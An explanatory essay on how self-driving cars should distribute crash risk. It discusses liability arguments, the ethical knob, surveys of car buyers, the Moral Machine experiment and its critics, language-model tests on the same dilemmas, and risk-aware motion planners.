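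The argument does support a more modest rule that doesn't require the car to know anyone's history. Berkey points out that pedestrians endanger nobody by walking and cyclists endanger others only slightly, whereas people in vehicles expose others to a serious risk. It seems fair that people in vehicles should bear more of that risk. Berkey thinks it may even be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian to save several occupants.

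### People with no part in the danger

Janey's claim to protection rests on the distinction in political philosophy between option luck, which results from a gamble someone chose to take, and brute luck, which happens to people regardless of their choices. It seems unfair to make Janey suffer for Jerry's gamble. A German government commission adopted a similar rule to protect uninvolved people.

Kauppinen does not think bystanders should always be safe, though. In one of his cases, misleading signs send three marathon runners off the closed route, and they jump over a barrier in front of a car. The driver can't stop and can avoid them only by steering towards Ned, who is walking back to work. The runners had good reason to think there was no traffic, so they are no more liable than Ned. Kauppinen concludes that the driver should steer towards Ned, because it is better to endanger one innocent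 person than three. Hübner and White, who give people outside the car's path a stronger right to be left alone, would presumably disagree. They would differ on whether Ned's lack of involvement protects him in its own right or only when somebody else is liable.

It can also be unclear who counts as uninvolved. Kauppinen asks whether the person knowingly did something that forced somebody to bear a risk. By this test, the cyclist in the three-option example has the same standing as Janey and Ned. She knew that roads are dangerous, but she did not create this emergency by riding lawfully in the next lane.

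### Creating the danger by breaking a rule

Suppose the three runners are instead students racing each other home from a party, and they jump over a wall in front of a truck without looking. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not steer onto the footpath and endanger a man walking there, even though three people may die instead of one. The students caused the emergency, and the man should not suffer for their fun.

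On this view, people are responsible for an emergency if they acted voluntarily, could have known that they risked creating one, and had a reasonable alternative. Someone who runs into the road to escape a terrorist attack had no reasonable alternative. A small child who chases a ball into the road presumably doesn't understand the risk.

Breaking a traffic rule is therefore a poor guide to liability. If two people push a third into the road, the victim is in the car's way, but Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the pushers. People can also break a rule without creating the emergency. Goodall imagined a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the one with the helmet would cause less injury but, as Evans and colleagues note, would discourage people from wearing helmets. Hitting the other would look like a punishment. Furey and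 Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, describe a similar choice between two car passengers and think it immoral to steer into the one wearing a seat belt. The missing belt did not cause the emergency, so their judgement must rest on incentives or fairness instead of liability for the danger.

Software would have to infer people's mental states to tell the students from the marathon runners. Kauppinen thinks that people do this fairly well and that cars won't be able to soon, even if their planning software includes a term for responsibility. He considers a compromise in which human drivers take over where collisions with people are likely. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that this would be a mistake, because human drivers would injure more people, many of them blameless too. Kauppinen also allows that some unjust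 harm may be acceptable if total harm is much lower.

### The grounds applied to the three-option example

The table ranks the manoeuvres under three simple rules. Its figures are the occupant's risk for the first rule, the total risk to everyone else for the second, and the expected deaths for the third, with each pedestrian's risk counted at half.

| Rule | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
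| Protect the occupant | Brake (0.02) | Swerve (0.04) | Barrier (0.55) |
| Make the user bear the risk | Barrier (0) | Swerve (0.48) | Brake (0.60) |
| Halve the rule-breakers' risk | Brake (0.32) | Swerve (0.52) | Barrier (0.55) |

Protecting the uninvolved cyclist would rule out swerving but leave open the choice between braking and the barrier. The one-half discount on the pedestrians' risk is arbitrary, but braking ranks first with any discount greater than one-sixth.

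Kauppinen's answer would depend on why the pedestrians are crossing. If they are reckless, they are more liable than a careful occupant, and the car should presumably brake. If they are fleeing an attacker, only the occupant is liable, and the car should hit the barrier. Swerving is wrong in both cases, even though it has the lowest expected number of deaths.

### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues, a team of philosophers and engineers in France, designed a procedure that can give weight to both occupants and people outside the vehicle. Under their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the worse the injury they face, the stronger the claim. Each also has a valence, a rank meant to reflect how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. Designers choose what the ranking depends on. The published example ranks people by age and by whether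 they are pedestrians or passengers. Young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers.

The planner estimates harm by multiplying the change in speed a collision causes by a factor for the person's physical vulnerability. It treats a collision as severe if that change exceeds about 25 km/h for a pedestrian or 28 km/h for people in a vehicle that crashes head-on. A change of 28 km/h gives occupants roughly a 10 per cent chance of serious injury. To allow for error, the planner usually gives a manoeuvre an 80 per cent chance of going as intended and a 20 per cent chance of ending in one of the neighbouring paths.

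A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between the people inside and outside the car. Under one profile, risk-averse altruism, the car protects the highest-ranked road user unless this would put its passengers at severe risk. Under another, threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this would put someone of higher rank at severe risk.

Evans and colleagues test both profiles on a car with three passengers that can hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian ranks highest and the car's own passengers lowest. The last two columns give expected harm on the planner's scale.

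| Speed | Profile | The car hits | Harm to passengers | Harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Risk-averse altruism | Pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 |
| 54 km/h | Threshold egoism | Wall | 12.64 | 1.57 |
| 27 km/h | Risk-averse altruism | Wall | 4.86 | 0.56 |
| 27 km/h | Threshold egoism | Pedestrian | 1.12 | 4.51 |

At the higher speed every collision is severe, so both profiles reverse their choices. The "altruistic" car runs over the pedestrian and the "egoistic" one hits the wall. Each profile limits how much harm the people it disfavours must bear, but the switch is too abrupt. Just above the threshold, the altruistic car would run over the young pedestrian to spare its passengers a 10 per cent chance of serious injury. A gradual trade-off between the two harms would avoid this, and Evans and colleagues accept that many other compromises are possible. They also leave open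 which profile a car should have.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

If buyers could choose the profile, many would probably choose one that protects them. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed 1,928 people in the United States in six online studies between June and November 2015. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

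| Study | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy the car, imagining a relative on board? | Median 19 out of 100 if it minimises casualties, 50 if it protects passengers |
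| 4 | 267 | How many of 100 points would you give a car that kills its passenger to save ten people? | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without |

Most participants thought that cars should minimise casualties and were happy for other people to own such cars, but they were less willing to buy one themselves. The researchers call this a social dilemma. A law could require all automated cars to minimise casualties, but if it put people off automated cars altogether, the delay in adoption might cause more deaths than the law prevented.

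Furey and Hill deny that moral cars conflict with cars that people will buy. They point out that most people think you may refuse to divert a trolley from five strangers onto your own four children, so a car that favours your family may be moral too. They blame the apparent conflict largely on the Moral Machine, which in their view shows people only cases that favour saving the greater number. Their example is a good objection to only counting lives, but it doesn't explain the survey results. Participants in the third study rated sacrificing the car's occupants above the midpoint for morality even when a relative was in the car, but still didn't want to buy a car that would do this. The surveys also ended before the Moral Machine went online in 2016.

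A better reason for caution is that the surveys presented deaths as certain and concerned cars that hardly anyone had used. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warned that opinions might change. In Krügel's representative German survey, which used traffic situations involving risk, participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. This makes sense because agreeing to a slightly higher risk is very different from agreeing to die. Berkey also expects people to buy impartial cars once they understand how much safer automated driving is overall.

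### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a knob that lets the passenger choose how a self-driving car weighs lives. The altruistic mode puts other people first, the impartial mode counts everyone equally and the egoistic mode puts passengers first. When no passenger is in danger, the setting makes no difference and the car minimises deaths.

To handle risk, they add a continuous version in which the weights for a passenger's life and another person's life add up to 1. Suppose a passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's life 0.4. If swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing the pedestrian, the weighted harms are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, the weighted harm of going straight would fall to 0.28 and the car would go straight,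 although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

In the three-option example, the same method gives the surprising result that how selfish the owner is affects which other people the car endangers. The car hits the barrier if the occupant's life counts for less than about 0.94 times as much as anyone else's. If it counts for between 0.94 and 6 times as much, the car swerves and endangers the cyclist. If it counts for more than 6 times as much, the car brakes and endangers the pedestrians.

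Contissa and colleagues think the knob has a legal advantage. Many legal systems allow a defence of necessity, which excuses people who harm somebody else to escape an immediate danger to their own lives. A passenger might have this defence where a programmer, who is not in danger, might not. But the passenger chooses the setting calmly and in advance, which makes the excuse less convincing than a frightened driver's. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the defence would cover extreme settings. If the passenger's life had a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian's 0.05, the car would kill the pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10 per cent risk of death. They would have legislators or courts limit how selfish a setting may be, and would hold the manufacturer liable if the knob allows illegal settings. They also expect selfish owners to pay more for insurance.

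Higher premiums would help compensate victims, but they would also let rich people buy priority on the road, which Berkey objects to. Kauppinen would let users choose to sacrifice themselves but not to protect themselves by shifting harm onto an innocent person. Even a self-sacrificing setting needs limits, because an owner may have a child in the car.

### The case for a mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller also argued that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a slide presentation of their article, gives an example in which one car carries one person, another carries two, and everyone in one of the cars must die. Each car is equally likely to be the one that controls which car that is. If both cars minimise harm, one person dies. If both protect their own passengers, either one or two people die, an average of 1.5.

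The table shows Johanna's chance of death, given that she is equally likely to be any of the three people. The figures for cases where her setting differs from everyone else's follow from the same assumptions.

| | Others minimise harm | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises harm | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the others do, Johanna is safer if she protects herself. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all face a 50 per cent risk instead of a possible 33 per cent. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A mandatory setting would solve it, because Johanna could accept the harm-minimising rule knowing that nobody else could exploit her.

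Personal settings can pass the danger to people who had no say, which is also the weakness of Millar's proposal for the tunnel problem. Pedestrians have no setting of their own, so they could not even protect themselves in the same way. This weakness remains even if, as a defender of personal settings can argue, people disagree about morality and a single rule overrides their views.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings and proposes having none. Without them, the rest of the car's software would still determine who faces the danger, as it does in a car built only to avoid crashes.

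The risk that a mandatory rule would put buyers off is more serious, though the German results suggest it may be smaller than the 2016 study implied. Gogoll and Müller show that drivers do better under a common rule than when they all protect themselves, but their argument leaves open which rule to impose. In some traffic, a rule of braking by default, or one that makes vehicle users bear more of the risk, might also leave drivers better off.

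## Age, sex and status: what people say they want

A common rule for all cars could take account of who people are, as well as where they are and what they have done. If the cyclist in the three-option example were 20 and both pedestrians were 75, many people would say the car should protect her because she is young. If she were a doctor, far fewer would admit to wanting the car to protect her for that reason.

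### Years of life and fair innings

One argument for favouring the young is based on the years people have left. If death is bad because of the life it takes away, a death at 20 is usually worse than a death at 75, and a car that minimises harm should count lost years instead of deaths.

The "fair innings" argument is based on how many years people have already lived. John Harris, the philosopher who described the survival lottery, set it out in *The Value of Life* (1985). The name comes from cricket, where an innings is a turn at batting. On this view, everyone ought to have a life of reasonable length, perhaps 70 years. Someone who dies sooner misses part of that fair share, and any years beyond it are a bonus.

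Suppose people aged 20, 45 and 75 can expect to live about 60, 36 and 12 more years, and the car's occupant is 45. The table gives the expected years of life lost under each manoeuvre and the manoeuvre each argument supports. It uses a strict version of fair innings that counts only deaths before 70.

| Ages | Brake | Swerve | Barrier | Fewest years lost | Fair innings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
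| Pedestrians 75, cyclist 20 | 7.9 | 30.2 | 19.8 | Brake | Brake |
| Pedestrians 45, cyclist 20 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 19.8 | Barrier | Swerve |
| Pedestrians 20, cyclist 75 | 36.7 | 7.2 | 19.8 | Swerve | Swerve |

If the pedestrians are elderly and the cyclist is young, the fair-innings argument and counting years of life both favour braking, which is the worst option by number of deaths. The two arguments give different results if the pedestrians are 45. Under the fair-innings argument, all four lives then count equally because nobody has had a fair innings, so swerving is again the best option. Counting years gives the cyclist's life much more weight than anyone else's.

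Counting years also justifies preferences that most of its supporters don't want. Women live longer than men on average, and rich people live longer than poor people, so a car that saved the most years would tend to favour women and the rich. It would also favour healthy people over many disabled people. The strict fair innings rule avoids this, but under it a pedestrian's claim to protection would fall sharply the day she turned seventy.

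The argument from equal standing is incompatible with both. Harris himself gave a version of it in the same book. Everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and nobody knows how long that will be. On this view, a woman of 75 crossing the road has as much right as anyone else not to be run over.

Defenders of age rules can answer that age differs from sex or race because everyone who lives long enough is young first and old later. The philosopher Norman Daniels made this point about health care in the 1980s. A rule that protects the young more gives each person extra protection early in life and less later, so it may treat whole lives equally even though it treats people of different ages unequally at any one time. This is a good answer for people born after the rule begins, but those who are already old by then would get less protection without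 having had the extra protection when they were young.

Both arguments for the young are strongest in medicine, when a hospital can't treat everyone. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair, in their book on self-driving cars, discuss triage in the French Revolutionary Wars, on the *Titanic* and during the COVID-19 pandemic as precedents for choosing by personal characteristics. But someone could accept the fair innings argument in hospitals and reject it for cars, because a doctor who gives the last ventilator to a younger patient fails to rescue the older one, while a car that turns towards an old cyclist to spare a young pedestrian kills the cyclist.

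A planner can ignore age when valuing lives and still use it when estimating risks. Older pedestrians are more likely than younger adults to die from the same impact, so a planner that counted every death equally and estimated the risks accurately would give older people slightly more protection, if it could recognise them.

### The Moral Machine

The largest body of evidence about what people want comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a car whose brakes had failed and two groups of one to five characters, and the player chose which group would die.

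*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reproduces one of these dilemmas in words. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers, who are a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. We can't tell from one answer whether a player who makes the car swerve is protecting the children or thinks that pedestrians should come before passengers.

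The researchers separated these motives with conjoint analysis, a method that market researchers and political scientists use to find out how much each feature of a complex option matters. It works as follows:

1. The game varies several features at once and assigns them at random. Young groups are therefore as likely as elderly ones to be passengers, or to be in the car's path.
2. The analyst works out how often players spared young groups, averaging over everything else that varied, and does the same for elderly groups.
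3. The difference between the two shares is the effect of age. Because the other features are balanced, they can't explain the difference.

The effect for age was 0.49. One group always dies and the other lives in these dilemmas, so players must have spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group 25.5 per cent. The effect for staying on course instead of swerving was only 0.06, a split of roughly 53 to 47 per cent.

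The game measured nine such preferences. From strongest to weakest, players preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers, people of higher status (executives) over those of lower status (homeless people), the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest was a slight preference for staying on course.

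Awad and colleagues also compared individual characters with an ordinary adult. Players were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than the adult, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were most likely to spare babies in strollers, girls, boys and pregnant women. They were less likely to spare criminals than dogs, which is a reason not to program cars to follow these preferences directly.

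The sizes of the effects depend partly on the game's design. In dilemmas about sex, the game always set an all-male group against an all-female one, and it did much the same for age, fitness, status and species. In the supplement to their article, Awad and colleagues estimate that including pairs of similar groups, such as men against men, would have roughly halved those five effects and increased the effects of swerving, being a passenger and crossing illegally. We can therefore trust the direction of the preferences more than any exact ratio between them.

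### Three clusters of countries

The game recorded where players were, so the researchers calculated the nine effects separately for 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

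The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, and the preference for sparing people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern players also strongly preferred to spare women and fit people, and their preference for humans over pets was weaker than in the other clusters. All three clusters preferred to spare law-abiding pedestrians to about the same extent.

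Some of the national differences correlate with economic and institutional conditions. Players from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred saving executives over homeless people. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, presumably because more people there break such rules and fewer are punished. These correlations suggest that the answers reflect something real about each society. They also make the answers harder to use as moral advice, since a preference for executives that grows with inequality looks more like an effect of that inequality than a moral insight.

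The players were volunteers. About 70 per cent were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the census on age, sex, income and education, and most effects barely changed, apart from the preference for pedestrians. However, reweighting assumes that elderly women who play an online game about self-driving cars think like elderly women who don't. Hölzer notes that so few people in African countries took part that no African cluster emerged.

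The oldest quarter of survey respondents shared the preference for the young, as did men and women, rich and poor, and the religious and the non-religious. But so many respondents were in their twenties and thirties that the oldest quarter includes many people who are not old. Its answers may therefore not show what old people prefer.

### Letting people answer "equally"

Players of the game could not say that age or sex should make no difference. The psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) ran three studies and argued, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, that this omission produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment.

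In an April 2019 survey, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain said how self-driving cars should be programmed, considering one feature, such as sex, at a time. Roughly half had to choose which of two groups the car should kill. The others could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally. On sex, 87.7 per cent of those who had to choose saved women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those who had the third option chose equal treatment.

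The contrast also explains why the 87.7 per cent figure is compatible with such a weak effect in the Moral Machine. When sex is the only difference between two victims, even a faint preference decides the answer. In the Moral Machine, other factors could outweigh that preference, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve. The share of people who have a preference is therefore a poor measure of how strong it is.

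The third option was the only one that didn't mention killing, which may have made it more popular. For their second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

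In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One decided using only "structural" features, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent of participants. This result is less useful than it seems because the study bundled the personal features together. Neither car matched the views of a participant who wanted cars to favour children but thought it outrageous to favour executives.

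### The experimenters' reply

In a response printed alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues accept that how people are asked affects what they answer, but deny that their method forced anyone to be prejudiced. Every dilemma varied at least two features, so a player who thought age irrelevant could have decided on other grounds, such as always staying on course. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

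They also object to the wording of the third option. "Treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds kind, but the same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Even the milder rewording in the second study lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, including the one on age, where it fell from 77.3 to 61.1 per cent.

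The researchers' best evidence comes from a previously unpublished part of the Moral Machine. After 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player who wanted to treat them equally could leave it in the middle or move it there. Over 99 per cent of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which gave the researchers answers from 585,531 people.

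When asked directly, players most often favoured humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. They most often chose the middle position, favouring neither side, on fitness, sex, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. Surprisingly, they also most often wanted equal treatment regardless of status, although they had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues think the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that the players would not want anyone to act on.

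The sliders are not a neutral test either, because they started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices. Somebody who had spared the young found the slider already leaning that way, and some people will leave a slider near where they find it. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at players who had moved the slider in question. That excludes players who left the slider alone, but not those who adjusted it too little. But the status slider must often have started off-centre too, and players dragged it back to the middle, so they evidently could correct the estimate when they disagreed with it.

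### A pair of figures in dispute

Most people who would ignore sex and status still seem to want cars to save the larger group, but writers disagree about one piece of evidence. Paulo and Kirchmair say that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6 per cent preferred to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer, citing the study's supplementary table, argues that Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the figures, and so their book may lose a central piece of support.

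The published text fits Paulo and Kirchmair's reading much better. In the first study, equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about the number of lives. If 81.6 per cent had chosen equal treatment on that question in the second study, its share would have risen by more than thirty points. Yet Bigman and Gray call lawfulness the only substantial departure from the first study, and no fall in support for equality was larger than 27 points. It seems more likely that the table was mislabelled or that Hölzer misread its labels than that the researchers failed to mention a reversal in public opinion. The evidence for a preference for larger groups doesn't depend on this one study, since that preference was the second-strongest effect in the dilemmas and showed up clearly on the sliders.

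### Impartiality instead of equality

Participants who chose "treat them equally" may have had quite different policies in mind, because a car that must hit either a man or a woman can't give both the same outcome. Their answer therefore gives a programmer very little guidance. In 2021 Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were less outraged by cars that killed at random than by cars that deliberately killed members of one group, which might suggest that these participants wanted the car to choose at random.

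Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a different explanation, using the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality. Gert calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration doesn't influence it. For cars, the excluded considerations are the victims' personal characteristics. Excluding them doesn't settle what the car should do, so the programmer must add a rule that does.

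A car could be impartial by staying on course, choosing at random, alternating between the two options from one emergency to the next, or always swerving left. Suppose a woman is in its path and a man is in the next lane. Staying on course would kill the woman, but the rule is impartial because it would have killed the man if they had changed places. It doesn't give them equal chances, though, so someone who understands equality as equal chances could still object.

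The rules can also give very bad results when used alone. In one of Paulo and colleagues' cases, a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right only the mother. Staying on course is impartial but kills both, and a random choice among the three options has a one-in-three chance of doing the same. The obvious solution is to combine two rules, first excluding the option that kills an extra person and then choosing at random between the other two.

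Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine dilemmas in November 2023 to find out which rule people prefer. The victims differed in age, sex or status, and participants could sacrifice one, sacrifice the other or choose an impartial rule. The impartial rule was sometimes staying on course, sometimes a random choice and sometimes alternation. Overall, participants chose it 68 per cent of the time. They chose it 76 per cent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 per cent when it meant a random choice and 61 per cent when it meant alternation.

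This gives some support to braking in lane as a default, although the study was small and left out risk. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may like inaction because it involves no deliberate decision to kill. That reason is weaker for a programmer, who chooses the rule in advance.

The type of victim mattered more than the rule. The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. The last two columns give the share of participants who chose the equal or impartial option.

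| Feature | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Equal option (2020, second study) | Impartial option (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, weakly | Equal | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Status | Higher status | Equal | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | Young, strongly | Young | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Most people choose equal treatment regardless of sex or status when they have that option. Their answers about age depend on how the question is asked. A majority chose equality when Bigman and Gray offered it, but a majority spared the child when the alternative was a concrete rule that might kill one. Paulo and colleagues warn that the different wording makes the two studies hard to compare. The simplest reading is that many people are torn, and accept equality between young and old as a principle more readily than they accept its results.

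None of this settles the three-option example, since harm minimisation, maximin and lotteries are all impartial. Impartiality would only stop the car from changing its choice because the cyclist is 20 or the pedestrians are homeless.

### Asking language models

Researchers have also tested large language models, the software behind chatbots, on these dilemmas. Developers are giving these models more decisions to make, including in robots, though today's cars are steered in an emergency by trajectory planners, which are a different kind of software.

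Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of such models on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. The same conjoint analysis gave every model nine effects, which Takemoto compared with the human ones. If *m* is a model's effect for a feature and *h* is the human effect, the distance between the model and people is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

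Larger models came closer to the human averages, but a model with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) was only about 21 per cent closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size alone explained about half the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones.

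Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better alignment with human preferences. LaCroix's objection to using such data as an answer key applies here too, because the human averages include the preference for executives over homeless people, which the players mostly rejected on the sliders. A model that matched people on the other eight features but ignored status would score worse than one that also copied this bias.

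Forcing a choice also causes problems when the dilemmas are put to language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that in initial trials, the models often refused to answer because of their safety training. An analysis that needs an answer to every dilemma can't account for these refusals or for a preference for equal treatment, which is not the same as refusing.

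Models can also favour different groups in different settings, an inconsistency that averages can hide. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested models for controlling robots in care and service settings. In Chinese-language care scenarios, 14 of 16 sets of results strongly favoured the young. In Chinese-language service scenarios, 13 of 16 leaned towards the elderly. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, always favoured people of lower status in 9 sets of care results and those of higher status in 14 sets of service results.

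People may also think age or status matters differently in a nursing home than in a shop, so it can be reasonable for a model's answers to vary with the setting. But when the models adjusted for different countries' attitudes to status, they ranked the countries correctly about as often as they reversed them. A developer who wanted a machine to ignore status would do better to withhold that information than to rely on the model's estimate of local attitudes.

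### What the answers can support

Harris returned to the subject in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), which attacks the whole experiment. As he reads its argument, researchers find out what the public prefers and present cars that follow those preferences as publicly accepted. They then treat that acceptance as moral permission for manufacturers to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris thinks every step of this argument fails.

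Widespread agreement on a preference certainly does not, by itself, justify acting on it. If most people in a country would rather a car killed a homeless man than an executive, the homeless man has not agreed to anything, and the survey does not weaken his objection. Bigman and Gray make a similar point by imagining that the game set Black people against white people. The totals might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

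Awad and colleagues have a fair reply to this criticism, because they write that public preferences need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy" and that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word. Hölzer reports that Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the experimenters, said they included social status to show the limits of using such data for policy. They argue that public acceptance matters because, if ethicists agreed on a rule that the public found intolerable, people would refuse to use the cars and the rule would protect nobody.

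Harris's reading has some basis, though. The article also calls the strongest preferences "building blocks" for machine ethics and expresses hope for machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences" once a community has agreed on them. A reader could easily take those phrases to mean that the survey is a first draft of the rules.

The argument from acceptance supports a limited use of the data. Germany's official ethics rules forbid distinctions by age, and Awad and colleagues warn that a government with such a rule will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. The evidence for this prediction is good, because the preference for children was strong in every kind of player and also appeared when players used the sliders. The likely backlash is a reason for the government to explain its rule before such a crash, but it doesn't show that the rule is wrong.

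The answers are of limited use even as predictions. Like the 2016 surveys of car buyers, the game presented deaths as certain and concerned cars that hardly anyone had used. Its victims were also strangers, shown only as icons. Awad and colleagues expect that opinions may change once real cars have killed people whose names are widely known.

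## Distributing risk instead of choosing victims

Most of the time, an automated car's choices only affect who faces slightly more danger, whereas players of the Moral Machine chose who should die. Suppose an automated car is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right endangers the cyclist, who has no protection from an impact, while moving left endangers the car's occupants, because the truck is much heavier. Geisslinger (2024) uses this case in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* to show that even a car's position in its lane favours some people over others.

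Some engineers and ethicists conclude that a self-driving car should distribute risk fairly at every moment, instead of following a special rule for choosing victims in emergencies. On this view, a crash dilemma is the extreme case, in which every available path carries a high risk. Geisslinger and four colleagues argued for this approach in 2021, noting that a car's planning software, unlike a trolley, has no default path.

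Distributing risk still produces victims, because a small risk that a fleet imposes often enough will eventually kill someone. But when the designers choose the rule, nobody can say who that will be, and most of the people exposed to the risk will not be harmed.

### When it is permissible to impose a risk

A strict right not to be exposed to any risk of being killed would forbid driving, since every journey puts somebody in slight danger. Yet such a right might seem to follow from a right not to be killed. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore asks when one person may expose another to risk.

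Standard risk analysis permits a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Hansson objects that the benefits may go to one person and the harm to another. In his view, everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk, and others may override that right only if the risk is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that benefits that person. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to travel.

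Someone who only cycles benefits less from this exchange, but she may still gain if automated cars are safer for her than human drivers. Hansson's test would rule out cars that made passengers safer by making her worse off than before. The test applies to a whole practice rather than a single manoeuvre, so it can't determine how far from her a car should drive.

### From sampled paths to risks

In February 2023, Geisslinger and colleagues published the final version of their work on the planner outlined in the first section, and they released the code. They cite Hansson's book for their definition of risk, but their formulas contain no term for whether the person at risk benefits.

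The planner generates paths by varying the car's sideways position and its speed at the end of the next two seconds. It plans again every tenth of a second, so the car follows only the beginning of each path before choosing another. A road user's risk on a path is again the probability of a collision, *p*, times the harm if it happens, *H*:

R = p × H

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where the other road users will go. For each future moment, the network gives a most likely position and a spread of possible positions around it. The planner then calculates the probability that the outlines of the car and the other road user will overlap.

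The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses m and speeds v, and α is the angle between their directions, A's change of speed is

Δv_A = [m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

If a car weighing 1,500 kilograms hits a stationary pedestrian weighing 75 kilograms at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only about 0.5. The planner converts this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

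H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash reports, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle the collision damages. *H* is the probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard six-grade medical scale.

The model excludes age and sex. Its designers also corrected a bias in the crash reports, where collisions on the driver's side looked worse because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Without this correction, the planner could have favored hitting other cars on the passenger's side.

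They say they don't want to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But the model counts only injuries of grade 3 and above, so it gives a broken thigh bone the same weight as a death and ignores minor injuries. This is also a value judgement, although it may be a reasonable one for software that has to evaluate many possible collisions in a fraction of a second.

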